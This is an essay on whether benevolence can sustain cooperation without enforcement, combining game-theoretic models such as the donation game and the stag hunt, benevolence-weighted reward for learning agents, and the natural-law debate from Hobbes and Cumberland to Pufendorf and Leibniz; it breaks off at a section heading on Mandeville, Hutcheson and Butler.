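# Can benevolence sustain cooperation among learning agents without external enforcement?

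## What it would mean for benevolence to enforce itself

Thomas Hobbes held in *Leviathan* (1651) that people keep their agreements only under a power strong enough to punish those who break them. Richard Cumberland replied in *A Treatise of the Laws of Nature* (1672) that benevolence towards everyone also makes each person happiest, so people benefit from keeping their agreements even without a sovereign. They were arguing about natural law and the state, but the same problem has since come up for game theorists, biologists, and computer scientists training artificial agents that learn from reward.

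Benevolence here means valuing another's good for its own sake. A shopkeeper who gives honest change to protect their reputation is prudent, and may or may not also be benevolent. To model this, suppose that an agent maximises its own payoff plus *w* times the sum of the others' payoffs, where *w* is its benevolence weight. A selfish agent has a *w* of 0, and an agent with a *w* of 1 values everyone's payoff equally.

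### Two games

Anna and Ben each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate. A player who cooperates loses 1, and the other player gains 3. This is the donation game, and its payoffs are as follows (Anna's first).

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Anna defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Ben defects, she gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Either way, she gets 1 more by defecting, and the same is true for Ben. Two selfish players therefore both defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. A situation like this, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect, is a social dilemma.

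A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. By 1951, John Nash had proved that every game with finitely many strategies has at least one equilibrium, though sometimes only if the players randomise. The Nobel Prize committee treats that result as the groundwork for the later study of conflict and cooperation in its background paper on the 2005 economics prize. The donation game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players defect. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain 1 by switching. Any promises Anna and Ben make beforehand do not change the payoffs in the table.

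The stag hunt, based on a story in Rousseau, poses a different problem. Two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch hares alone.

| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Anna hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Ben hunts the stag, Anna does best to join him, since she gets 9 rather than 8. If he hunts hares, she does best to hunt them too, since she gets 7 rather than 0. So the game has two equilibria, one better for both players than the other, and selfish players could settle on either. Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt* (2003), contrasts this with the prisoner's dilemma, the family of games to which the donation game belongs. In the prisoner's dilemma, individual rationality conflicts with mutual benefit, whereas in the stag hunt the rational choice depends on what a player thinks the other will do.

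Suppose Anna gives probability *p* to Ben's hunting stag. She then expects 9*p* from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*, from hunting hare, so stag is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 7/8. If she thinks Ben is equally likely to hunt either, she expects 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from hare.

### When an agreement enforces itself

In economics, *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) describes a self-enforcing agreement as one in which no outside party detects violations, assesses damages or imposes penalties. Each side decides whether to continue, and stops if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. The injured party's only recourse is to end the arrangement, according to a book chapter with the same title (Telser, 1987).

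In the donation game, for example, suppose that after each round there is an even chance that Anna and Ben will play again, and that a single defection ends their cooperation for good. Defecting gains Anna 1 now but loses her 2 in every later round. She can expect one later round on average, so she would give up 2 to gain 1, and she therefore cooperates. The break-even chance of another round is 1/3, and below that she defects.

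Anna doesn't have to care about Ben at all to behave this way, but she does need him to respond to what she does. She stays honest because he would penalize her for dishonesty. An agreement can therefore enforce itself in Telser's sense even if it rests only on the threat of losing a customer.

In a looser usage, any Nash equilibrium counts as a self-enforcing agreement, because once the players have agreed on it, nobody gains by departing from it alone. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) trace this view to a 1974 paper by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Aumann later argued against it in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), using the stag hunt with the payoffs above.

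In his argument, Anna tells Ben that she will hunt stag. If she means it, she wants him to believe her, because her payoff rises from 0 to 9 if he joins her. If she secretly intends to hunt hare, she still wants him to believe her, because her payoff rises from 7 to 8 if he hunts stag. She would make the same promise either way, so it gives Ben no information about what she will do, and agreeing on the good equilibrium does not by itself get them there.

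People are sometimes less suspicious than Aumann predicted. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play Aumann's game, along with two versions that gave the lone hunter a better payoff, against randomly changing partners. When one player could first send a written statement of intent, pairs reached the good outcome 86% of the time, against 16% without messages. When the sender had to fix her action before writing the message, the figure fell to 38%. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, got a result much closer to Aumann's prediction from students in Manchester, where both players announced their intentions at once. In a game where his argument applies, pairs who had both announced the better option then both carried it out on 32 of 130 occasions (25%). In a similar game where the safe choice paid the same whatever the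 partner did, so nobody had a reason to mislead, they did so on 137 of 148 (93%). Charness reran the Manchester payoffs with one-way messages, and 84% of pairs reached the good outcome. He suggested that two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret, or that the two groups of students expected different things of each other, but left the question open.

The most informative result for the dispute between Hobbes and Cumberland comes from a control in which Charness used a prisoner's dilemma. 79% of senders announced that they would cooperate, but only about 10% of all choices were cooperative, and both players cooperated in just 2 of 90 pairings. Talk can help when players lack only the assurance that others will cooperate, but it did almost nothing in this game, where each player earned more by defecting.

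Benevolence could help in both the stag hunt and the donation game. In the stag hunt, it would fix the problem Aumann identified. If Anna plans to hunt hare but gives Ben's payoff a weight above 1/7, she no longer wants him to hunt stag alone, because the one point she would gain is worth less to her than the seven he would lose. If Ben knows this about her, he can treat her promise as evidence of what she plans to do. Cooperation is harder to sustain in the donation game, because benevolence must outweigh a real gain from defecting. Game theory can determine how large a weight that takes.

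### Four things that can hold cooperation up

Suppose an observer sees Anna and Ben cooperate round after round in the donation game. There are several possible reasons, with very different implications for Hobbes.

A sovereign may enforce cooperation, as Hobbes proposed. If a court fines every defector 2, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3. That is less than the 2 from cooperating, so selfish players cooperate.

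The players may punish each other, or bystanders may do it for them. Peer punishment changes the payoffs just as a court's fine does, but the punisher usually gives something up to punish, so we need to explain why a selfish peer would do it.

Repetition may be enough to sustain cooperation, as in Telser's account, and so may reputation, where third parties who have heard what Anna did withdraw their cooperation. According to the folk theorem, a very general result in game theory, when patient players repeat a game without a known end, an equilibrium can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold them down to. That includes steady cooperation in the donation game. Steady defection remains an equilibrium too, so the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, Aumann said that the theory of repeated games can account for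 altruism, trust and loyalty in terms of selfish maximising. If he is right, a long record of kind behaviour between people who expect to meet again is weak evidence of kind motives.

Or Anna may cooperate because she cares how Ben fares, and would do so even if there were no court, no retaliation, no one watching and no further rounds.

Only this last case, motive alone, is benevolence without external enforcement. An external sanction here is any reward or penalty that someone other than the agent attaches to its conduct. Repetition therefore belongs with the sovereign, even though no institution is involved and the parties are free to leave, because a partner who walks away is imposing a penalty. Cumberland's reply to Hobbes would be much less interesting if it only recommended being nice to people one expects to deal with again. In practice these supports for cooperation occur together,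 so a researcher who wants to see what motive does alone has to remove the others, for example by studying a single anonymous encounter in which nobody can retaliate.

### Agents that learn from reward

So far, Anna and Ben have read the table and worked out what to do. Many of the agents on which researchers now test cooperation instead learn by reinforcement, or trial and error. Nobody tells the agent which action is right. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted.

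Some algorithms change the policy directly, making actions that led to higher returns more likely. Others, such as Q-learning, keep an estimate of each action's value. After every step, the agent adjusts the old estimate slightly toward the latest result, and it comes to favour the action with the highest estimate.

When such an agent plays the donation game with partners who cooperate half the time, cooperating earns it 2 or −1, and its estimate for cooperating settles around 0.5. Defecting earns it 3 or 0, and its estimate for defecting settles around 1.5, so it learns to defect. If its partners are also learning, they learn to defect too, and soon everybody earns 0. Mutual defection is the game's Nash equilibrium, and the agents reach it without having the concept.

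An agent of this sort is an independent learner: it learns from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. This approach is simple, but it has a known problem, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*: whenever one agent improves its policy, the environment changes for the others. This hardly matters in the donation game, because defecting is better by 1 whatever the partners do. In the stag hunt, it can determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Learners that start by acting at random get 7.5 on average from hunting hares and 4.5 from hunting the stag. They shift towards hares, which lowers the stag's expected reward for everyone else, and they may never hunt the stag together often enough to learn that this equilibrium is worth 9 each.

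The payoff from the game is the agent's extrinsic reward. A designer can add another term, called an intrinsic reward, to the agent's learning objective. Suppose this term is the partner's payoff, with a *w* of 1. Against the same partners, who cooperate half the time, cooperating is now worth 3 on average (0.5 for the agent and 2.5 for the partner) and defecting is worth 1 (1.5 for the agent and −0.5 for the partner). With the same learning rule that led it to defect before, the agent now learns to cooperate. This agent is benevolent in a thin sense by the definition above, because the partner's payoff enters its objective directly and not as a means to later reward.

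### Three tests

To call benevolence self-enforcing is to make more than one claim, and evidence for one of them is easily taken for evidence of another.

An agent passes the incentive test if, given its motives, it sees no gain from defecting. A selfish player of the donation game fails because defecting gains her 1. An agent with a *w* of 1 passes because defecting would gain it 1 but leave its partner 3 worse off, which it counts as a net loss of 2. In the stag hunt, even a selfish player passes if she expects her partner to cooperate, so passing there is not evidence of benevolence.

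The invasion test is whether benevolent agents keep their share of the population when selfish ones enter it. Suppose a hundred agents, ninety of them benevolent with a *w* of 1 and ten selfish, are paired at random for the donation game. The benevolent agents always cooperate and average about 1.7 points, while the selfish ones always defect and average about 2.7. The gap is 1 whatever the mixture, because both kinds receive the same help from others and only the benevolent agents lose a point by helping. If agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring or attract more imitators, the benevolent share shrinks each generation, unless something brings benevolent agents together more often than chance would. The benevolent agents therefore fail the invasion test, even though they pass the incentive test because none of them ever has a reason, given its own preferences, to act differently.

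An agent passes the retention test if it stays benevolent as it continues to learn. Suppose learning adjusts *w* towards whatever value brings in more extrinsic reward. In the donation game, an agent whose *w* falls far enough starts to defect and earns 1 more per round. Learning then removes the agent's benevolence even without an invader.

A designer can prevent this by fixing *w* permanently. Whether that makes the designer an external enforcer, like Hobbes's sovereign, depends on what they do afterwards. A designer who writes the term into the agent's objective and then leaves has shaped its motives, much as an upbringing might, but does not reward or punish anything it does later. The designer becomes an enforcer if they stay and correct the agent each time it strays.

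## Cumberland's case against Hobbes

Hobbes's argument for a sovereign starts from equality. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he observes that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks people are roughly equal in intelligence too, and offers as evidence that nearly everyone is content with their share of it. This equality leaves everyone vulnerable to the others, but with some hope of getting what they want.

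Hobbes argues that two people become enemies when they want the same thing and cannot both have it. A man who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to join forces and take it from him, and they will then face the same danger from someone else. The most reasonable protection is "anticipation", mastering as many people as possible, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat. Some people also enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, so those who would be content with modest bounds cannot survive by defence alone. People also expect others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and will fight over slights as small as a word or a smile. Hobbes therefore lists three causes of quarrel: competition, distrust (which he calls "diffidence") and glory.

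Hobbes uses "war" for the whole period in which everyone knows that others are willing to fight, whether or not they are fighting, just as "bad weather" means a tendency to rain over many days. While war lasts, nobody farms, builds or trades, because nobody can count on keeping the results. Hobbes reminds readers who find this too bleak that they lock their doors against their fellow citizens and their chests against their own children and servants, even with laws and officers to protect them.

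### Laws that are unsafe to follow alone

Hobbes argues that fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life incline people towards peace, and that reason can work out its terms, which he calls laws of nature. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, he says that before there is any government, everyone has a right of nature, the liberty to use their own power to preserve themselves. The laws of nature require people to seek peace, to give up their right to everything if others will do the same, and to keep their covenants, which are agreements in which at least one side has to trust the other to perform later. In chapter 15, he adds gratitude, readiness to pardon and fairness in judging, among others, and sums up all the laws in a version of the golden rule.

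These laws always bind in conscience (*in foro interno*), so everyone must want them to take effect. They bind people to act (*in foro externo*) only when it is safe. Someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would make himself "a prey to others", like a lone cooperator in the donation game. Covenants therefore need a power that can threaten a punishment greater than the benefit people expect from breaking them. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes concludes that people can create such a power only by all giving their whole strength to one man or one assembly and accepting what it does as their own act.

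Hobbes does allow for better motives. In chapter 15 he describes a man who keeps his word out of "Noblenesse or Gallantnesse of courage", because he scorns to owe his contentment to fraud. Such a man needs no sovereign, but Hobbes thinks him rare, and his motive is closer to pride than to concern for the person he promised. Hobbes discusses benevolence under the law of gratitude, where he describes the prudence of an honest shopkeeper. Nobody gives anything, he writes, except with a view to his own good, so if givers expect to be disappointed, there will be no beginning of benevolence or trust.

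### The Foole

Hobbes has a character he calls the Foole raise the obvious objection. The Foole agrees that people make covenants and that breaking them may be called injustice, but he asks why it should be unreasonable to break one when doing so benefits him, especially if he gains so much that he no longer needs to fear anybody.

Hobbes limits his reply to cases where the other party has already performed or where there is a power to make the Foole perform. He then argues that a reckless act doesn't become reasonable just because it happens to turn out well. He adds that nobody can survive in a state of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenants in effect declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, and no group will knowingly take him in or keep him. If he survives, it is because of other people's mistakes, which he could not reasonably count on.

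Hobbes's answer is weak where it relies on the word "declares", since a man who cheats in secret declares nothing. The answer then depends on how likely others are to find out. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (Moehler, 2009) assigns numbers to the Foole's choice under a sovereign. Cheating gives her 6 if nobody finds out and −2 if the sovereign detects it and takes her life, though −2 is a small loss for an execution. With a 3/8 chance of detection, cheating is worth 3 on average, less than the 4 she would get by cooperating with another cooperator. On the same figures, cheating is worth more than cooperating whenever the chance of detection is below 1/4.

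The reply also shows that Hobbes thought some agreements could hold before there was a sovereign. They hold because the threat of being cast out by allies deters cheating. This threat is an external sanction of the kind Telser described.

### Temptation or distrust

Philosophers who have modelled Hobbes's argument as a game disagree about which game it is. John Rawls and David Gauthier took it to be a prisoner's dilemma, with attack as defection. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that this leaves out Hobbes's modest people, who would rather live in peace than conquer their neighbours and attack only because they are afraid. Fear has no role in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player certain of the other's cooperation would still defect.

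They argue that this reading still fails if the game is repeated. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. If there is no known last round, the folk theorem allows both steady peace and steady war, whereas Hobbes claimed to prove that war would follow.

Moehler argues instead for an assurance game, the family to which the stag hunt belongs. He relies on the separation between Hobbes's second law of nature, to give up one's right to everything if others will, and his third, to keep covenants. On this reading, people in the state of nature would all like to leave it and lack only the assurance that others will do their part. The temptation to cheat arises only after they have formed a society, and the sovereign must then punish every Foole. In Moehler's payoffs, each player gets 4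 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with −2. A selfish player should therefore cooperate only if she thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to cooperate.

Schaefer and Sohn agree that distrust is central, but point out that Moehler's game doesn't lead to war, since universal cooperation is one of its equilibria. They add that real people could also talk, or act one after the other, which would make peace easier to reach. Talk may help less than they suppose, because in Moehler's payoffs a player who plans to defect still wants the other to trust her, which raises her payoff from 0 to 3. Aumann distrusted promises in the stag hunt for the same reason. Acting in turn helps more, because once one player has cooperated, the other gets 4 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting. This fits Hobbes's view that a covenant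 binds when the other side has already performed.

Schaefer and Sohn also complain that Moehler leaves out people who enjoy conquest, whom they call dominators. Two other models include them. Hun Chung (2015) proves that when players cannot tell whether they face a dominator or a modest person, war is the only equilibrium if there are enough dominators or if people value their own lives highly enough. Peter Vanderschraaf (2006) simulates a population that learns from experience, and finds that even a tiny proportion of dominators eventually drives the modest to attack too. Without any dominators, the population stays at peace. Schaefer and Sohn themselves argue that people care about how much they have compared with others, and that uncertainty about how strongly others feel this is enough to make trust break down.

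Benevolence would affect these games differently. In the donation game, Anna will cooperate whatever she expects of Ben if her benevolence is strong enough. In an assurance game, selfish people already want to cooperate with cooperators, and benevolence helps by making misplaced trust less painful. Suppose each player in Moehler's game has a *w* of 1/2. Cooperating with a defector is now worth −0.5 to her, since she takes some satisfaction in the other's 3. Defecting on a cooperator is worth 2, and mutual cooperation 6. She should therefore cooperate if she thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is above 1/9, whereas the threshold for a selfish player was 2/3.

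Dominators would undo much of this. If there are a few of them, nobody can identify them, and trusting one is fatal, then a kind person has much the same reason to lock the door as a selfish one. Schaefer and Sohn's explanation is even less hopeful, because someone who wants to have more than others in effect has a *w* below 0 and resents their gains.

### Cumberland's argument

Cumberland was a country clergyman when he published *De legibus naturae* (the Latin original of his *Treatise*), and later became bishop of Peterborough. Schneewind (2002), in *Richard Cumberland*, calls the book "rambling, badly organized", and it includes a long section on human physiology. Readers have to assemble its argument themselves. The reconstruction below mostly follows Linda Kirk's account in *Richard Cumberland and Natural Law* (2022, first published in 1987).

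1. People depend on one another. Many hands produce food, clothing and houses better than one person can, children need years of care, and a single will can achieve almost nothing alone.
2. Some things are good by nature, whether or not anyone desires or commands them. Something is good if it preserves the faculties of one or more beings, or enlarges and perfects them. Because people are alike, what is good for one of them, such as food, exercise and sleep, is good for the others.
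3. The good of a whole is greater than the good of a part. Where the parts need each other's help, whatever best preserves the whole also preserves the parts.
4. Rational beings form a whole of this kind.
5. The greatest possible benevolence of every rational agent towards all the others therefore makes up the happiest state of each and of all, and the common good is the supreme law.

The fifth step is the book's central proposition, worded here much like the English version on the reference page *Bishop Richard Cumberland*. Cumberland thought it necessarily true. By benevolence he meant willing and pursuing all the good things in our power, in the way that best enables ourselves and others to enjoy them, and he explained that this is the most that people can do. If everyone is already doing all they can for everyone, nobody can do more, so the proposition is close to true by definition as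 a claim about people taken together. Its claim about each person separately is much harder to defend.

Cumberland also needed to show that people are capable of such benevolence. Hobbes accepted that some animals live together peacefully, but thought that reason, speech and the love of honour make humans too different to do the same. According to Kirk, Cumberland replied that these traits strengthen the kindly inclinations that all animals have. He argued that human passions are strong, but that the brain can curb them because it is large and well supplied with blood. If children are born unfit for society, he thought this proved little, because the nature of a species shows in its healthy adults.

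Kirk points out that Cumberland's argument from animals assumes nothing about their intentions. Animals that care for their young and their own kind tend to prosper, and humans are animals. This is evidence that helping others benefits the helper, and it would be just as good if the helpers' motives were selfish.

Cumberland's treatise requires more than helpful behaviour. *A Brief Disquisition of the Law of Nature* (1692), James Tyrrell's English abridgement of it, made with Cumberland's approval, teaches that people should pursue their own happiness only so far as it contributes to the common good and forms part of it.

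### Why he needed sanctions

Even if it is sound, an argument of this kind shows only that benevolence is wise. Hobbes had said at the end of chapter 15 that the laws of nature are really theorems about how to survive, and become laws only when someone with the right to command lays them down. The scholar John Selden had made a similar objection. Jon Parkin's foreword to the treatise, *Richard Cumberland and Natural Law* (2005), which has the same title as Kirk's book, explains that Cumberland accepted the objection but refused to make the human sovereign the source of the command. He therefore had to show from nature, without appealing to scripture, that God commands people to pursue the common good.

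Cumberland argued from the predictable consequences of good and bad conduct. People who act against the common good suffer from bad consciences, and those who behave as Hobbes describes end up in Hobbes's state of war, which Cumberland regarded as their natural punishment. People who act for the common good enjoy happiness, peace, prosperity and security. Cumberland inferred that whoever made the world this way wants people to be benevolent.

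On Parkin's reading, these rewards and punishments are signs of God's will and do not create the obligation. Similarly, someone who gets a shock from a fence learns that the farmer wants people to keep out, but any duty to keep out comes from the farmer's right to the field.

Cumberland knew that natural consequences are unreliable, because some crimes remain secret and some criminals are too strong for anyone to punish. Kirk quotes Cumberland's answer that even "the most secret actions cannot be concealed" from God, who will supply in the next life any justice missing from this one. Cumberland argued that reason makes this probable, and relied less on Christian revelation than many of his contemporaries did. He thought ordinary people could manage with smaller but certain rewards or "obscure hints of greater ones".

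This let Cumberland answer the Foole, who asks why he should keep a covenant if he can break it safely. Cumberland could reply that nobody can ever break one safely. Hobbes had ruled out this reply by writing in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* that nobody has natural knowledge of what happens after death, so the afterlife could not count in deciding whether to keep a covenant.

Tyrrell, a sympathetic reader who wrote with Cumberland's approval, doubted that benevolence is always rewarded in this life. In his dedication, he agreed with Samuel Parker, another of Cumberland's followers, that the natural rewards of virtue are not always enough, and that only the hope of a future life can support people through every misery. He therefore wrote more about the afterlife than Cumberland had.

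Two of these sanctions, guilt and the pleasure of helping somebody, come from within the agent. Retaliation and lost trust come from other people, and judgment after death comes from God. Cumberland's God acts as an enforcer because he watches what people do and rewards or punishes them for it. He is unlike a designer who writes benevolence into an agent's objective and then leaves the agent alone.

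### Two definitions in one edition

The first edition of 1672 was badly printed, because Cumberland was not near the press and, according to the friend who oversaw the printing, a youth set the type and made many errors. But Kirk found that copies of the edition contain two versions of the definition of the law of nature at the start of chapter 5, and that the change between them alters Cumberland's theory.

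In what she identifies as the earlier version, the law of nature is a proposition that the nature of things impresses on the mind by the will of the first cause. It points out the action that will most promote the common good, which is also the only way individuals can obtain complete happiness. This version contains no rewards or punishments as such. In the revised version, people are rewarded if they perform the action and face "sufficient punishments" if they neglect it. Cumberland added that the definition now has two parts, a precept and a sanction. He explained that rewards and punishments are sufficient if they are so great and certain that always promoting the public good obviously does more for a person's complete happiness than doing anything against it.

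Cumberland's condition is very nearly Hobbes's. Hobbes wanted a punishment greater than the benefit people expect from breaking their covenants, and Cumberland wanted consequences that make the public good each person's best choice. Both conditions would keep a purely selfish person in line if she believed in the penalties, but the two men differed over who administers them.

Kirk takes the two definitions as evidence that the book contains two theories. In what she calls the "conventional" theory, people see by reason that pursuing the common good benefits themselves and others, and this becomes a law because God commands it and enforces it with sanctions. In the "utilitarian" theory, humans have never been solitary and can realise their nature only in society. Caring for others is part of being human, and people ought to do it because it fulfils the nature of the species and preserves it.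 This obligation can't be reduced to self-interest and doesn't come directly from God's will or from any sanction, though God remains the first cause. Kirk finds the utilitarian theory less prominent in the book and less coherently expressed, and thinks Cumberland clearly chose the conventional one only on second thoughts.

Only the utilitarian theory would give benevolence a force of its own, and Cumberland held back from it elsewhere too. Kirk notes that in chapter 4 he denies that calling an action most agreeable to human nature is the same as saying that people ought to do it, chiefly because the statement leaves God out.

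Cumberland saw the danger that the conventional theory would turn morality into enlightened self-interest. He replied that people discover their obligation in a different order from the one in which God founded it. They begin with their own advantage because it is closest to them, and only on reflection do they grasp the wider good that includes it, so self-interest looks more fundamental than it is. Kirk is rightly unsatisfied with this reply. If God ensures after death that everyone gets what they deserve, anyone who looks that far ahead can expect to benefit from doing good, and the obligation may be prudential after all.

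On Parkin's reading, Cumberland has a partial defence. If sanctions are only signs of God's will, a person can learn from them what God wants and then do it for a better reason than reward. But this defence concerns why people ought to be benevolent, and Hobbes was also asking what will actually stop them from attacking each other. In his revised definition, Cumberland answers that question by appealing to sufficient rewards and punishments.

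### Dying for one's country

The third premise treats the good of the whole and the good of its parts as going together, and for most of the book Cumberland avoids cases where they conflict. But he had to address the case of the soldier, and he held that the law of nature can require people to give "the last drop of our blood" for religion or the public welfare.

In a passage Kirk quotes, Cumberland argues that we owe our fellow citizens our lives if they ask for them in an extreme emergency. He reasons that they have preserved our lives many times over, and that their help gives us education, security, company and everything else that makes life worth living. He thought such cases were rare but still fell under the law of nature.

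But settling a debt does not necessarily make someone better off. A soldier keeps the benefits he has already enjoyed whether he fights or runs, and if he expects to die, he has no later rounds in which to lose anything by running. Kirk remarks that being killed cannot do us good in any simple sense, and that Cumberland seems to combine his two theories here because neither is strong enough alone. An afterlife would make the sacrifice benefit the soldier, but only by adding an outside reward.

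A benevolent soldier might go anyway. If he values each of his neighbours' lives as much as his own and can save several of them by staying at his post, then he most wants to stay. So benevolence can explain the sacrifice, but it doesn't make him happier than he would have been at home. Cumberland needed it to do both, because his central proposition is that benevolence produces the happiest state for each person as well as for all.

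### From all to each

The same difficulty arises in ordinary life whenever someone can benefit from cooperation without contributing. In the donation game, Anna and Ben both do better if both are benevolent than if neither is, but Anna does better still if only Ben is. So the fact that everyone gains if all are benevolent doesn't imply that each person gains by being benevolent.

Cumberland's comparison of society with a living body obscures the problem of free-riding. An organ that stopped doing its share would soon die along with the body, but a person in a large society can take without giving for a lifetime, because one person's contribution makes little difference to whether the society survives. The state of war works poorly as a punishment for the same reason. It falls on everyone, including those who behaved well, so the prospect of it gives an individual little reason to hold back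 if others are going to attack anyway.

The step holds for people who are already benevolent. With a *w* of 1, Anna passes the incentive test and is best off, by her own standards, when both cooperate. But this gives a selfish Anna no reason to become benevolent, and Cumberland was writing against Hobbes, who thought that people act for their own good.

Cumberland's claim also holds in the stag hunt, since no hunter gains by deserting partners who keep to the hunt. If Moehler is right that Hobbes's problem is one of assurance, then Cumberland was right that good conduct benefits each person, once the others can be relied on, without a sovereign to punish anyone. Selfish hunters would get the same result, however, so benevolence matters mainly as a reason for people to trust each other. If people are also tempted to cheat partners who cooperate, as the Foole is, Cumberland has to fall back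 on conscience, retaliation or God. Hobbes had already offered retaliation in his reply to the Foole, and in both versions it fails to deter crimes that stay secret.

### The sovereign stays

Cumberland still thought people needed government. Parkin describes the sovereign in Cumberland's ninth chapter as almost Hobbesian, with authority over war and peace, citizens and foreigners, and religion as well as civil affairs. In the late 1660s some Anglican writers, including Parker, had argued that natural law requires religious dissenters to obey the ruler, and critics had accused them of following Hobbes. A strong sovereign suited the politics of Cumberland's book, which gave these writers a different foundation from Hobbes's for much the same power.

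Hobbes held that nothing is unjust until there is a power to compel people to keep their covenants, whereas Cumberland held that people have duties to each other before any such power exists and that rulers get their authority from the common good. Kirk describes a chain of command in which children answer to fathers, citizens to sovereigns and sovereigns to God, so that no human ruler's power is merely arbitrary. Cumberland therefore claimed that the law of nature is enforced even without a human sovereign. He did not plainly claim that it could work without sanctions, and when he revised his definition he made them part of the law itself.

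Both sides also cited peoples said to live without a state. Hobbes pointed in chapter 13 to peoples in America who, he said, had no government beyond small families and lived in a state of war. Tyrrell added travellers' reports to his abridgement to show that whole nations lived together amicably without magistrates or written laws. If the reports were right, people can keep the peace without a sovereign, but not necessarily through benevolence, since neighbours can punish each other by revenge, gossip or exclusion.

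## Later early modern answers, from Pufendorf to Hume

Suppose a stranger passing through town leaves Anna a purse of 100 coins, and she promises to send it after him. Nobody else knows about it. If she keeps the purse, the stranger will assume thieves took it on the road, and he will never come back to ask. Cumberland would have told Anna that God is watching. Over the next eighty years, other philosophers proposed that a command, a feeling or a social convention might stop her instead.

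A moderate amount of benevolence isn't enough to make Anna keep her promise. If a coin is worth as much to her as to the stranger, she gains 100 by keeping the purse and he loses 100. A *w* of 1/2 would make her cooperate in the donation game, where giving up 1 brings the other player 3. But here the same *w* makes her count his loss as only 50, so by her own valuation she is still 50 better off if she breaks her promise.

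### Pufendorf and the need for a superior

Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist, published his main treatise on natural law in 1672, the same year as Cumberland's. When critics accused him of Hobbism, which meant reducing moral and political obligation to self-interest, he used Cumberland in his defence. In his foreword, *Richard Cumberland and Natural Law*, Parkin counts at least forty references to Cumberland in the second edition of Pufendorf's treatise, published in 1684.

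The critics had some grounds. Hunter and Saunders (2003) explain in *Pufendorf on the Duty of Man* that Pufendorf saw natural law as a set of rules for cultivating the sociability that peace requires, and agreed with Hobbes that only a government with supreme power could make people secure. Unlike Hobbes, he held that a moral law already exists in the state of nature, and Cumberland was a useful ally on this point.

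Pufendorf still thought that obligation has to come from a superior. He defined law as "a will of a superior" that obliges those who depend on him to act as he prescribes, and duty as action that conforms to such a law. Before there is any government, that superior is God. Anna therefore ought to send the purse, whether or not she cares about the stranger, because God commands people to keep their word.

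Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz objected to this in a letter of 1706, published in English as *Opinion on the Principles of Pufendorf* (1988). Jean Barbeyrac, a French Protestant refugee who translated Pufendorf, later printed most of the letter with his own replies. Liberty Fund publishes the exchange in English.

Leibniz argued that if duty comes only from a superior, people without a superior have no duties, and a king who robs and tortures his subjects on a whim does nothing unjust. He knew Pufendorf could reply that God is superior to kings, but he answered that God has no superior and people still praise him for being just. Leibniz concluded that justice must rest on truths that nobody's will created, like those of arithmetic. Otherwise God could condemn the innocent, and his willing it would make it just.

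Barbeyrac replied that Pufendorf had never claimed God could make any act right. In Pufendorf's view, human nature and God's perfection determine what is just, and God's command creates the obligation to do it. Barbeyrac thought that if Anna sees that returning the purse would be fair, this "commits us only to recognizing that relation", and something more must constrain her freedom to act.

Leibniz also objected to Pufendorf's limiting natural law to this life. Pufendorf had done so because he thought only revelation could assure people of the next. Leibniz replied that most crimes go unpunished in this life. If Anna can get rich by a crime that nobody will discover, he argued, nothing will stop her unless nature or upbringing has made her take great pleasure in virtue and feel great distress at vice, "which is not everyone's good fortune". Leibniz valued such a character and wanted teachers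 to make virtue a habit, because he thought hope and fear could sometimes prevent harm but never lead people to do good. Elsewhere he defined justice as the charity of the wise, and love as taking pleasure in another's happiness. But he did not expect most people to love strangers this much, so he wanted natural law to include the afterlife.

In reply, Barbeyrac separated why people are obliged from what will get them to act. He thought that Pufendorf had answered the first question, and that Pufendorf's high opinion of people had led him to expect any reasonable person to act on seeing the law. On the second question Barbeyrac largely agreed with Leibniz, conceding that most people respond to their own advantage, above all to rewards and punishments after death. So God's command gives Anna a duty to return the purse, but it will move most people in her position only if they believe in the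 punishment.

Barbeyrac was not convinced that advantage could take the place of duty. Leibniz had remarked that even without God, people's concern for their own survival would involve considerable concern for others, just as bandits keep certain rules among themselves. Barbeyrac doubted that any bandit would refrain from taking more than his share if he saw a chance. In a separate discourse on civil laws, he observed that people restrained only by fear are ready to break the law as soon as they see how to escape the penalty.

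### Mandeville, Hutcheson and Butler

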